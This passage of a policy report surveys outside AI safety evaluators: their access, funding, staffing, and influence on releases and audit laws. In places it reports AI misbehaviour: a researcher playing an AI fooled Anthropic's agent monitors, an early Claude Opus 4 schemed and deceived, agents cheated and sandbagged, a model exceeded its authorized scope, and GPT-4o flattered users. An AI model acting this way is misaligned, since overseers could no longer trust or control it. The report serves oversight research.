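Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether its models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. They will study whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, records of changes to the training, and behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged.

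This is a lot of evidence, but OpenAI has a say in what Apollo sees. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because of technical difficulties, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain these limits publicly.

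According to Apollo's summary of its terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms would make it difficult for an employee to tell Apollo about a problem in confidence.

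METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, which can include cheating. METR can test checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's attempts and examine what OpenAI's monitors caught. It decides what to look for within that access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The two have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, of how well OpenAI's monitors recognize misbehaviour, but were still discussing its scope.

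Transluce has published the clearest access terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, beginning in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the task properly). Transluce's staff will be able to read raw reasoning traces from a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can ask for more, and will report publicly what they asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

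Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it finds that one of these models behaves deceptively in tests and the released models don't. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would read about this in the unredacted report, but the public would read only about the released models. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment for the work.

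Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of it. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description of what OpenAI has announced. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't give the public an independent check on OpenAI.

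Von Arx told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, which is true. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, expects outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice.

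The OpenAI agreements clearly fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad they exist. They could still produce good evidence on the questions they cover. An evaluator with the training data and the checkpoints may learn more about whether training rewards deception than one who spends months in general meetings. But a narrow scope depends on somebody having already guessed where the problem is. METR's staff at Anthropic have a better chance of finding a problem that neither they nor the company expected.

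### Outsiders without an agreement

These arrangements cover a handful of organizations. A university researcher who asks a developer for access won't normally get an unreleased model, a helpful-only version or the original reasoning traces, let alone interviews with staff. The researcher can use the public product, but only under the developer's terms of service.

Developers' terms of service usually forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, but testing whether the safeguards work often requires bypassing them. The developer's automated systems may not distinguish a safety researcher from someone who wants to build a weapon. They can close the researcher's account mid-study, and a researcher who breaks the terms also has to worry about being sued.

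An early case concerned an image generator rather than a frontier model. Around the beginning of 2024, the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney would produce near copies of scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned his account, then banned him again when he opened new ones.

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two commitments for developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The legal commitment was not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow reasonable rules on disclosing what they find. The technical commitment was to protect these people from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or by offering a proper appeal. Longpre and colleagues didn't think developers' existing programmes for researchers were an adequate substitute, since the company chooses who takes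 part. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

A safe harbor would have drawbacks. If a promise of good faith were enough to keep an account open, criminals would make the promise too. Third-party vetting reduces this problem, but it takes time and may favour researchers at famous universities. A developer could also protect researchers from lawsuits while still blocking its models' most dangerous answers. This would help people who study bias or privacy more than those who study biological weapons.

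The proposal has had limited success. Software companies often promise not to sue people who report ordinary security bugs, but these promises may not cover someone who persuades a model to give dangerous advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group were still asking developers for safe harbors, as part of a general system for reporting flaws in AI models (*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*). The agreements of late 2026 give much deeper access than a safe harbor would, but only to the organizations that signed them.

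### Research that needs no permission

A safety organization can avoid most of these problems by studying open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. In mid-2025, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI published the weights of their most advanced models, while Google DeepMind and xAI did so only for weaker ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

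Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, read its complete reasoning traces, fine-tune it and record what happens inside it. Nobody can close their account or replace the model halfway through a study, and other researchers can repeat every step on the same model. They lack only the last level of access, which covers the company's internal documents and full training data.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations from 2025 that METR carried out with no company involvement. All three covered open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and one also covered open-weight models from the Qwen family. The same list describes METR's evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships.

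Open-weight models are particularly good for testing evaluation methods. A researcher can train one to sandbag, or deliberately fail, on hacking tasks and then check whether a proposed test detects it. She knows the right answer because she built in the sandbagging, which she almost never would with a developer's unreleased model. Nobody should rely on a test that fails here, and even one that succeeds may still miss sandbagging that arose by itself in a more capable model.

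Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If that gap holds, a researcher who downloads the best open-weight model in December gets roughly the abilities that the leading closed models had in August. The delay may not matter much for many questions about how models reason or respond to training, but it matters more when an evaluator wants to warn people about a new ability before anyone can use it. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, so open-weight models are probably further behind the most capable models in existence than a comparison of released models suggests.

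Two models with similar scores can also behave very differently. A study of a DeepSeek model can't show whether OpenAI's latest training run taught its model to cheat, or whether OpenAI's monitors would detect the cheating. METR can investigate both questions only because OpenAI agreed to show it the run.

The short lag also means that open-weight models may themselves be dangerous, which gives outsiders another reason to study them. Anyone can strip out their safeguards, and a developer can't take back weights it has published. If an evaluator finds that a closed model gives real help with biological weapons, its developer can add filters or withdraw the model. But an open-weight model that gives the same help may be only about four months away.

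## What do outside organizations lose in compute, pay and staff?

An outside organization that gets to examine a model still has to pay for the tests and find people to run them. Developers have far more money for both, but how much this matters depends on the kind of research.

### Budgets

METR is one of the richer outside organizations. In 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in 2026 METR secured commitments of about $71 million over six months.

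METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $17 million for METR's work, more than all the contributions METR reported for 2024. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because donors can spread a commitment over several years.

Other organizations operate on much less money. Kahn reported that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, spent about $1.5 million in 2024, according to filing data on Siviq.

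By comparison, Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion or more in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, about 24 times METR's total spending in 2024. At that rate, METR's $71 million would last a little over four months. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had given a total of $40 million, in two donations, to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and supports safeguards. That is nearly five times what METR spent in 2024. Neither the $1 billion nor the $40 million includes what Anthropic spends on training its models and running them for customers.

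### Research that needs a lot of computing power

Computing power, or compute, matters most for research that involves training models. If a researcher suspects that a certain kind of reward teaches models to deceive people, she could test this by training one model with that reward and another without it, then repeating the comparison several times in case the first result was a fluke. She can do this with a small open-weight model on a modest budget, but the result may not hold for models as large as the ones developers sell. Only a developer can afford to repeat a frontier training run for an experiment.

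Long tests of AI agents also need a lot of compute. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, asks an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can complete some tasks that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An evaluator has to run many attempts, and needs both the models and servers for the agents to work on. A METR job advertisement (2026) mentions many thousands of containers (isolated software environments) running at once. METR has released its platform for running these tests, so a new organization doesn't have to build its own.

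Much other safety research needs hardly any compute. An evaluator can review a developer's risk report with a few careful readers. METR also ran an experiment that required access and a skilled person but no expensive training run. It sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for several weeks and try to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of the AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would still find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher's notes and brainstorming almost immediately if they had had access to them.

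### What a longer test costs

The basic cost of a set of tests is the number of tasks, times the attempts per task, times the price per attempt. Suppose Fernhill, the imaginary nonprofit with 40 hacking tasks, lets a model try each task ten times at $15 per attempt. The set then costs 40 × 10 × $15 = $6,000 for each model. Real prices vary widely with the model and how much text it reads and writes.

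Fernhill could save money by making only two attempts per task, but it would miss more of what a model can do. A model that can solve a task one time in five has a 64% chance of failing both attempts and appearing unable to do it. With ten attempts, the chance that it fails them all is 11%.

Suppose Fernhill's tasks become too easy and it replaces them with tasks that take ten times as long. If the price rises in proportion, each attempt costs $150 and the set costs $60,000.

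The cost may rise faster than that. An agent normally rereads its earlier work before each step, so with ten times as many steps, it writes ten times as much but reads about a hundred times as much. If reading and writing each accounted for half of the original $15, a longer attempt would cost $75 for writing and $750 for reading, and the set would cost $330,000. Developers often charge less for text that a model has recently read, and an agent can replace old text with a summary, so the actual cost would probably fall between the earlier figure and this one.

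In July 2026 Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for compute from Coefficient Giving. That would pay for 100 rounds of Fernhill's original tests, or for ten rounds of the longer tests at the lower estimate and one at the higher estimate.

Longer tasks also take more human time. If Fernhill wants to compare the model with people, it has to pay people to do the tasks. At $100 an hour, which is between the two rates METR paid programmers in its trials, one person's attempt at each of 40 four-hour tasks would cost $16,000. If the 40 tasks took forty hours each, it would cost $160,000. Fernhill's staff also have to check how the model got its results, because agents sometimes cheat, as METR has found in its own tests.

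### Free tokens

METR pays much less to run models than it otherwise would because developers give it free tokens, the small pieces of text by which they charge for use. A theft in March 2026, which METR (2026) described that August, gives some idea of what free use can be worth.

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server that held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had used AI to write an app for the server, and a bug in it silently switched off the login. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the key, and over three weeks used credits worth about $600,000.

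METR didn't notice the theft at first, partly because its own tests use so many tokens and produce so many odd error messages that heavy use looked normal. It also wasn't paying for the tokens, so its budget didn't limit their use, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. At the thieves' rate, a year's use would cost about $10 million, more than METR spent on everything in 2024. METR's own use may be higher or lower.

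A gift of tokens creates a different kind of dependence from a gift of cash, because an evaluator can save cash but not free use of a model. METR ended 2024 with $5.4 million in net assets, enough to cover about eight months of spending at that year's rate if its donors had left. Free tokens also make it easy to design tests that an evaluator couldn't afford at normal prices. After a few years of this, a developer that had never paid the evaluator could still disrupt much of its research by ending the free access.

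In other respects tokens are the safer gift, because METR's salaries don't depend on them. If a developer stopped providing them, METR could use donations to buy access to public models. That is realistic for an organization with $71 million in commitments, but much less so for one like Fernhill. Refusing the tokens now would also have the odd effect of sending donors' money to the companies that METR evaluates.

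### Pay and equity

METR has raised its pay sharply. In 2024 it advertised a salary of $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist. By June 2026 it offered technical staff a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116, and said it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more. The bottom of the new range is higher than the total pay of anyone named in METR's 2024 tax filing, even including pay from related organizations, though some of them may have worked for only part of that year.

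At these rates, thirty researchers at the bottom of the range would cost about $8.6 million a year, more than METR spent in 2024. AVERI's budget of $13 million comes to about $464,000 per employee per year, which has to cover all its other costs as well as pay, so AVERI couldn't pay many people the top of METR's range.

METR's base salaries may well be "competitive with top AI labs", as it describes them, but developers also offer equity, and a nonprofit has no shares to give. In an older listing, METR described its pay more precisely as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity".

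Two jobs with equal salaries can be very different offers if one includes shares. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher can earn $400,000 a year at METR, or the same salary at a developer plus shares worth $300,000 a year. If the share price triples before she can sell, each year's shares will be worth $900,000, and the developer will have paid her more than three times what METR would have. If the company fails and the shares become worthless, she will still have earned the same salary as at METR. Anthropic's planned public listing makes its shares even more attractive.

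Equity also complicates hiring from developers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares for some time, so even a new hire who wants to remove the conflict of interest by selling them may have to wait.

Nonprofits do have some advantages as employers. METR can probably sponsor foreign researchers for an H-1B work visa without entering them in the lottery that most American companies must use. It also matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. And some people would rather work for an organization that can criticize developers publicly, even if they earn much less there.

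METR has struggled to hire. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an interview relayed by Business Standard, when METR had around 35 employees, that the problem was talent rather than money. METR's progress report for March to June 2026 is more positive, and mentions strong interest from candidates and new researchers from top PhD programmes. Both accounts could be accurate, since an organization can get many good applications and still find few people who can run a difficult evaluation without much supervision. Kahn reports that few people combine the technical and governance skills that auditing needs, and that developers often hire them away.

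More money for one outside organization doesn't necessarily mean more people working on safety research. METR's website now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for Redwood Research, among its technical staff. If he has left Redwood, an experienced researcher has moved from one outside organization to another. An outside organization adds more to safety research if it trains newcomers, or attracts people who would otherwise have built more capable models, than if it hires from other safety organizations.

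### The rest of a founder's job

A researcher who joins a developer's safety team can leave fundraising, contracts and computer security to other departments. A founder has to do this work or pay someone else to do it. When AVERI launched, it still had to raise $5.5 million to reach its two-year goal. METR has advertised for an operations lead, at $181,000 to $240,000 a year, to handle financial transactions, governance documents, personnel records and legal agreements. It has also hired an experienced chief operating officer.

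An organization has to do more security work once it has access that other people want. In May 2026, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent staff deceptive messages and used AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated.

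Around the same time, an independent security researcher found a bug in METR's public website that could have exposed unpublished test results. The site's database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but METR had accidentally included some data from sensitive models. METR believes nobody stole any of it. It has since hired a security lead, paid outside consultants for more help, and made plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

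Much of this work costs about the same for an organization with nine employees as for one with ninety. If Fernhill hired an operations lead and an engineer to look after its servers, each at the bottom of METR's range for the job, the two salaries would total about $467,000 a year. METR can spread such costs over many projects, but Fernhill would have to raise this money before it tested any models. A founder can reduce the burden by starting under a fiscal sponsor, as Apollo Research did, or by choosing research that doesn't require secret information.

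### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

An organization can face legal trouble even if it avoids secret information. In August 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, which works on AI policy. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received one subpoena addressed to Encode and another addressed to him personally. Calvin accused OpenAI of legal intimidation.

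OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, learned of the subpoena when his roommate texted him that a man was at their door with legal documents (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI wanted the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among other things.

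The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued it for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI suspected that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, were behind some of its critics, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gets conspiracy brained, sues nonprofits*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He also said that OpenAI wasn't suing Encode or Calvin, and that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

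It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether a competitor was paying its critics, but demanding communications with journalists and lawmakers goes much further. Johnston said that The Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

Johnston said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news coverage of the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He suggested that making an organization uninsurable was one way to restrict what it could say. OpenAI may not have intended this, but a one-person nonprofit can't cope with being refused insurance as easily as a company with its own lawyers.

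Musk lost his case in May 2026. An advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had been justified in demanding so much from the nonprofits.

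## Can an outside organization change what a developer releases?

An outside organization can't order a developer to hold back a model, but it can influence a release by advising the developer beforehand, criticizing the release publicly afterwards, inventing methods that developers adopt, and carrying out assessments that a law requires. Advice has so far improved developers' tests more visibly than it has changed their decisions. Legally required assessments could become the most powerful of these, but in Illinois, the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, the audits won't begin until 2028.

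### Advice before a release

METR and other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published the model's weights in August 2025. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that it ran these experiments because developers usually test only the version they release, which doesn't show what an attacker could do by training it further.

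The experiments were meant to test whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls "High" capability. In October, METR (2025) described its role in them. Under OpenAI's guidelines, METR's recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, help to draw out or measure dangerous abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited ideas for mitigations. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to release the weights, and METR didn't assess this.

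METR received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from the same kind of experiment on an older model, o4-mini. After meeting with OpenAI's researchers, it made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so a new model's ProtocolQA score could strongly affect whether OpenAI classed it as High. METR asked for more checks of the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI corrected faults that had made models look better than they were, then retested all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on laboratory protocols into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors, which made the experiment more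 like what a serious attacker would do.

Other urgent requests were easier to meet. METR asked OpenAI to state what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and to distinguish tasks the model refused from tasks it couldn't do. It also asked for charts of how scores in biology and hacking rose when the model could use more computing power on its answers. OpenAI provided such a chart for one test, and METR counted the request as met.

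By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other eleven. OpenAI put the total at nine rather than eight, perhaps because it included the urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly met. OpenAI declined most of the suggestions for additional tests.

That request was for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published the paper, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore learn that the model fell short of High, but not how close it came.

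METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. But because OpenAI considers drafts confidential, METR had to remove a comparison of the draft and published papers, which it had used to discuss how OpenAI responded on the thresholds.

OpenAI reports in the model card for gpt-oss that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the experiments before the release and concluded that the model didn't reach High capability even after the fine-tuning. METR's advice improved the evidence available to the people who made the decision. It could have changed the decision only if the better tests had shown High capability, and OpenAI would still have decided how to respond.

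Apollo Research gave more direct advice in 2025, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and released a later version instead. But Anthropic said that its own staff had seen similar problems in early versions and had since largely fixed the underlying fault. Anthropic would probably have kept training the model anyway, so it's hard to tell whether Apollo's advice changed what it released.

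It is probably often hard to tell from public information whether an outside warning changed a release. A developer that delays a launch because of a warning doesn't have to tell anyone, and the outsider's contract may forbid the outsider from disclosing it. The public record may therefore understate how often advice works. It may also omit warnings that a developer ignored.

### When a developer stops its own release

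In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. An AI agent exceeds its scope if, for example, its user lets it change files in one folder and it also changes files elsewhere.

This is a much clearer case than gpt-oss or Opus 4 of testing that stopped a release, and the testing was internal. An internal safety team normally sees a model before any outsider, can keep testing it as it changes, and doesn't need an invitation to say that the company shouldn't release it. Its members may be in the meeting where executives decide. They know which delays would do little harm and which would ruin a product launch, so they can propose a fix that executives are likely to accept. METR had none of these advantages in the gpt-oss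 review.

Outside pressure may still have helped. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and METR and Redwood Research had published their investigation in August. An OpenAI employee who argued in September that an agent might exceed its authority could point to a case the whole industry knew about. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have made the same decision without that publicity. A company can also easily reverse its own decision to shelve a model.

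### Criticism after a release

Public criticism can make a developer withdraw a model quickly if the fault is obvious and the developer still controls the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the launch. It had gone ahead because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version.

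Insiders had noticed the problem here, but public complaints did more to change the release. They came mostly from ordinary users rather than safety organizations, and anyone could check them by talking to ChatGPT for a few minutes. But few users would notice that a model had become better at helping someone make a biological weapon, and a responsible evaluator wouldn't publish a demonstration. The public would then have to take the evaluator's word, and the developer could dispute the finding without showing its own evidence.

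METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports led the company to correct its arguments, but the models stayed on the market. This was reasonable, since METR agreed that the risk was very low. These reviews therefore don't show what would happen if METR publicly concluded that a popular model was too dangerous to sell.

Criticism can also affect the next release more than the current one. Anthropic now knows that METR will examine the wording of Anthropic's surveys, so it has a reason to write a better one before it trains its next model. This influence is plausible but very hard to measure.

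### Methods that developers adopt

The most widespread idea from METR's early work is a safety policy based on what a model can do. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It then decides which tests would show that a model was close to having that ability, and which safeguards such a model would need. The developer promises that if a model reaches that threshold before the safeguards are ready, it will pause deployment, or even training, until they are.

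METR, then called ARC Evals, set out this approach in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first such policy that month and credited METR's framework as an inspiration. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own policy in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised governments that they would write similar policies. METR later counted twelve companies that had published one.

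METR didn't achieve this alone. Some people at Anthropic wanted such a policy anyway, and the governments behind the Seoul summit could pressure companies in ways a small nonprofit couldn't. But the policies affected far more releases than a single evaluation could, because developers that adopt one have to apply it to every new model. METR's influence depended on explaining the idea well and persuading one respected company to go first, not on continued access.

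A developer that adopts a method can also change it. Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reasoning has some force, since a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones overtake it. But while Anthropic kept the tests and thresholds because they were useful to it, no outsider could make it keep the promise to pause, which was the part of the policy most likely to cost it money.

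Lawmakers have now made parts of this method compulsory. California already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require a framework that describes the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, and how it considers both before deploying a model. A developer may still make a major change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act would therefore also have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, as long as it explained why.

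### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only US AI law that requires an outside audit. The California and New York laws call for developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described commitment rather than a duty to be audited.

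From 2028, the Illinois act requires frontier developers to hire an auditor every year if their revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the act's definitions don't explain what counts as one. Owning shares in the developer would clearly disqualify an auditor. It's less clear whether a joint business would, such as the one Accenture has with Anthropic.

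The audit provisions don't require the developer to change auditors after a few years, and they don't bar the auditor from selling the developer other services. An auditor could therefore want to please the developer to win next year's contract, as auditors did in Gujarat. The act relies partly on disclosure instead. The audit report must name everyone who worked on it, list their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them, and the lead auditor must sign it.

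The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This is a major advantage over an evaluator that sees only what a developer agrees to show it. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, including the duty to follow its own framework. It doesn't have to establish whether the model is safe. Suppose a developer hires Fernhill, the imaginary nonprofit that tests hacking, as its auditor. The developer's framework requires a hacking test before employees use any new model, and Fernhill finds that the developer skipped the test for two models. Fernhill must describe this failure and recommend improvements. But if the framework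 had required a hacking test only once a year, and the developer had done so, Fernhill would have had no failure to report, even if it thought yearly tests were far too rare.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted version. DLA Piper notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted one. The act does exempt unredacted copies from freedom of information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain them sometimes.

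If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest developer covered, those maximums are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. The audit provisions don't stop a developer from selling a model after a bad report.

Publicity may matter more than the fine. An auditor's signed statement that a company broke its own safety rules could worry customers, insurers and investors, particularly if the company is publicly traded. Employees who want to delay a release could also tell their managers that a skipped test would appear in the next audit, which is a more persuasive argument in most companies than an appeal to caution.

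The act protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain colleagues. The list of people they can report to doesn't include outside evaluators, or even the developer's auditor. So an employee who told Fernhill about the skipped tests couldn't rely on that list for protection, though other laws might protect them.

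### Voluntary schemes in California and Europe

California has chosen to build a pool of trustworthy AI auditors before it requires anyone to use them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813, the other bill, concerns independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on how California will select and regulate them, and it must consult working groups on standards. Each recognized organization must report to the agency and the legislature every year. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary, so a developer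 can ignore it.

An early version of the bill would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. If a developer was sued over harm caused by a model that a recognized body had certified, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This would also have given developers a reason to choose a lenient assessor, since a careless certificate would have protected them in court just as well as a careful one. The early version would also have let the body withdraw its certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements. Neither provision appears in the summary of the final law.

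The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but signing it is a convenient way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for serious risks. A developer may skip this evaluation only if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

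The developer chooses the evaluator and decides for itself what to release. The evaluator can't block a release, but the European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act, and a critical outside report could give it grounds to do so. The code also makes an exception for developers that can't find an evaluator, so a shortage of outside organizations would weaken it. Even before testing anything, a new evaluator could make that exception harder to use.

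### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The accord that developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 goes further than California's requirements but has no legal force. Under the accord, as Desai describes it, a developer should bring in outside auditors or evaluators, its internal teams should deal with the risks identified, and an independent committee of its board should oversee the findings and the response. An alarming report would therefore at least reach people senior to the managers responsible for the model. But the developer would decide whether to do more tests, fix the problem or restrict the release, and nobody could fine it for doing nothing.

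Congress is considering a much stricter proposal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte with sponsors from both parties, went to committee on 23 July 2026 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill would create two levels of outside assessment. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay them, and the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework.

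A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organization with a federal licence. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards were good enough, for both released models and those used only inside the company. In the example of the developer that promised only a yearly hacking test, the verifier could call that promise inadequate.

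Under this standard, a model's safeguards would be adequate if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, which is difficult to judge. A verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small and disputed chance that the model helps somebody kill thousands of people. Honest verifiers could easily disagree, and a developer could look for one that valued the benefits highly.

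To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, whereas the Illinois rule covers only the auditor and its client. A new Commerce Department official would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and require verifiers to disclose their funding. The official would have to decide, for example, whether an existing organization such as Apollo Research, which sells evaluations to developers, could verify one company while earning income from another. The rules would also have to allow some payment from developers, unless somebody else paid the verifiers.

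The developer would still choose its verifier, which was one of the main faults of the old system in Gujarat. But the bill includes two protections that Illinois lacks:

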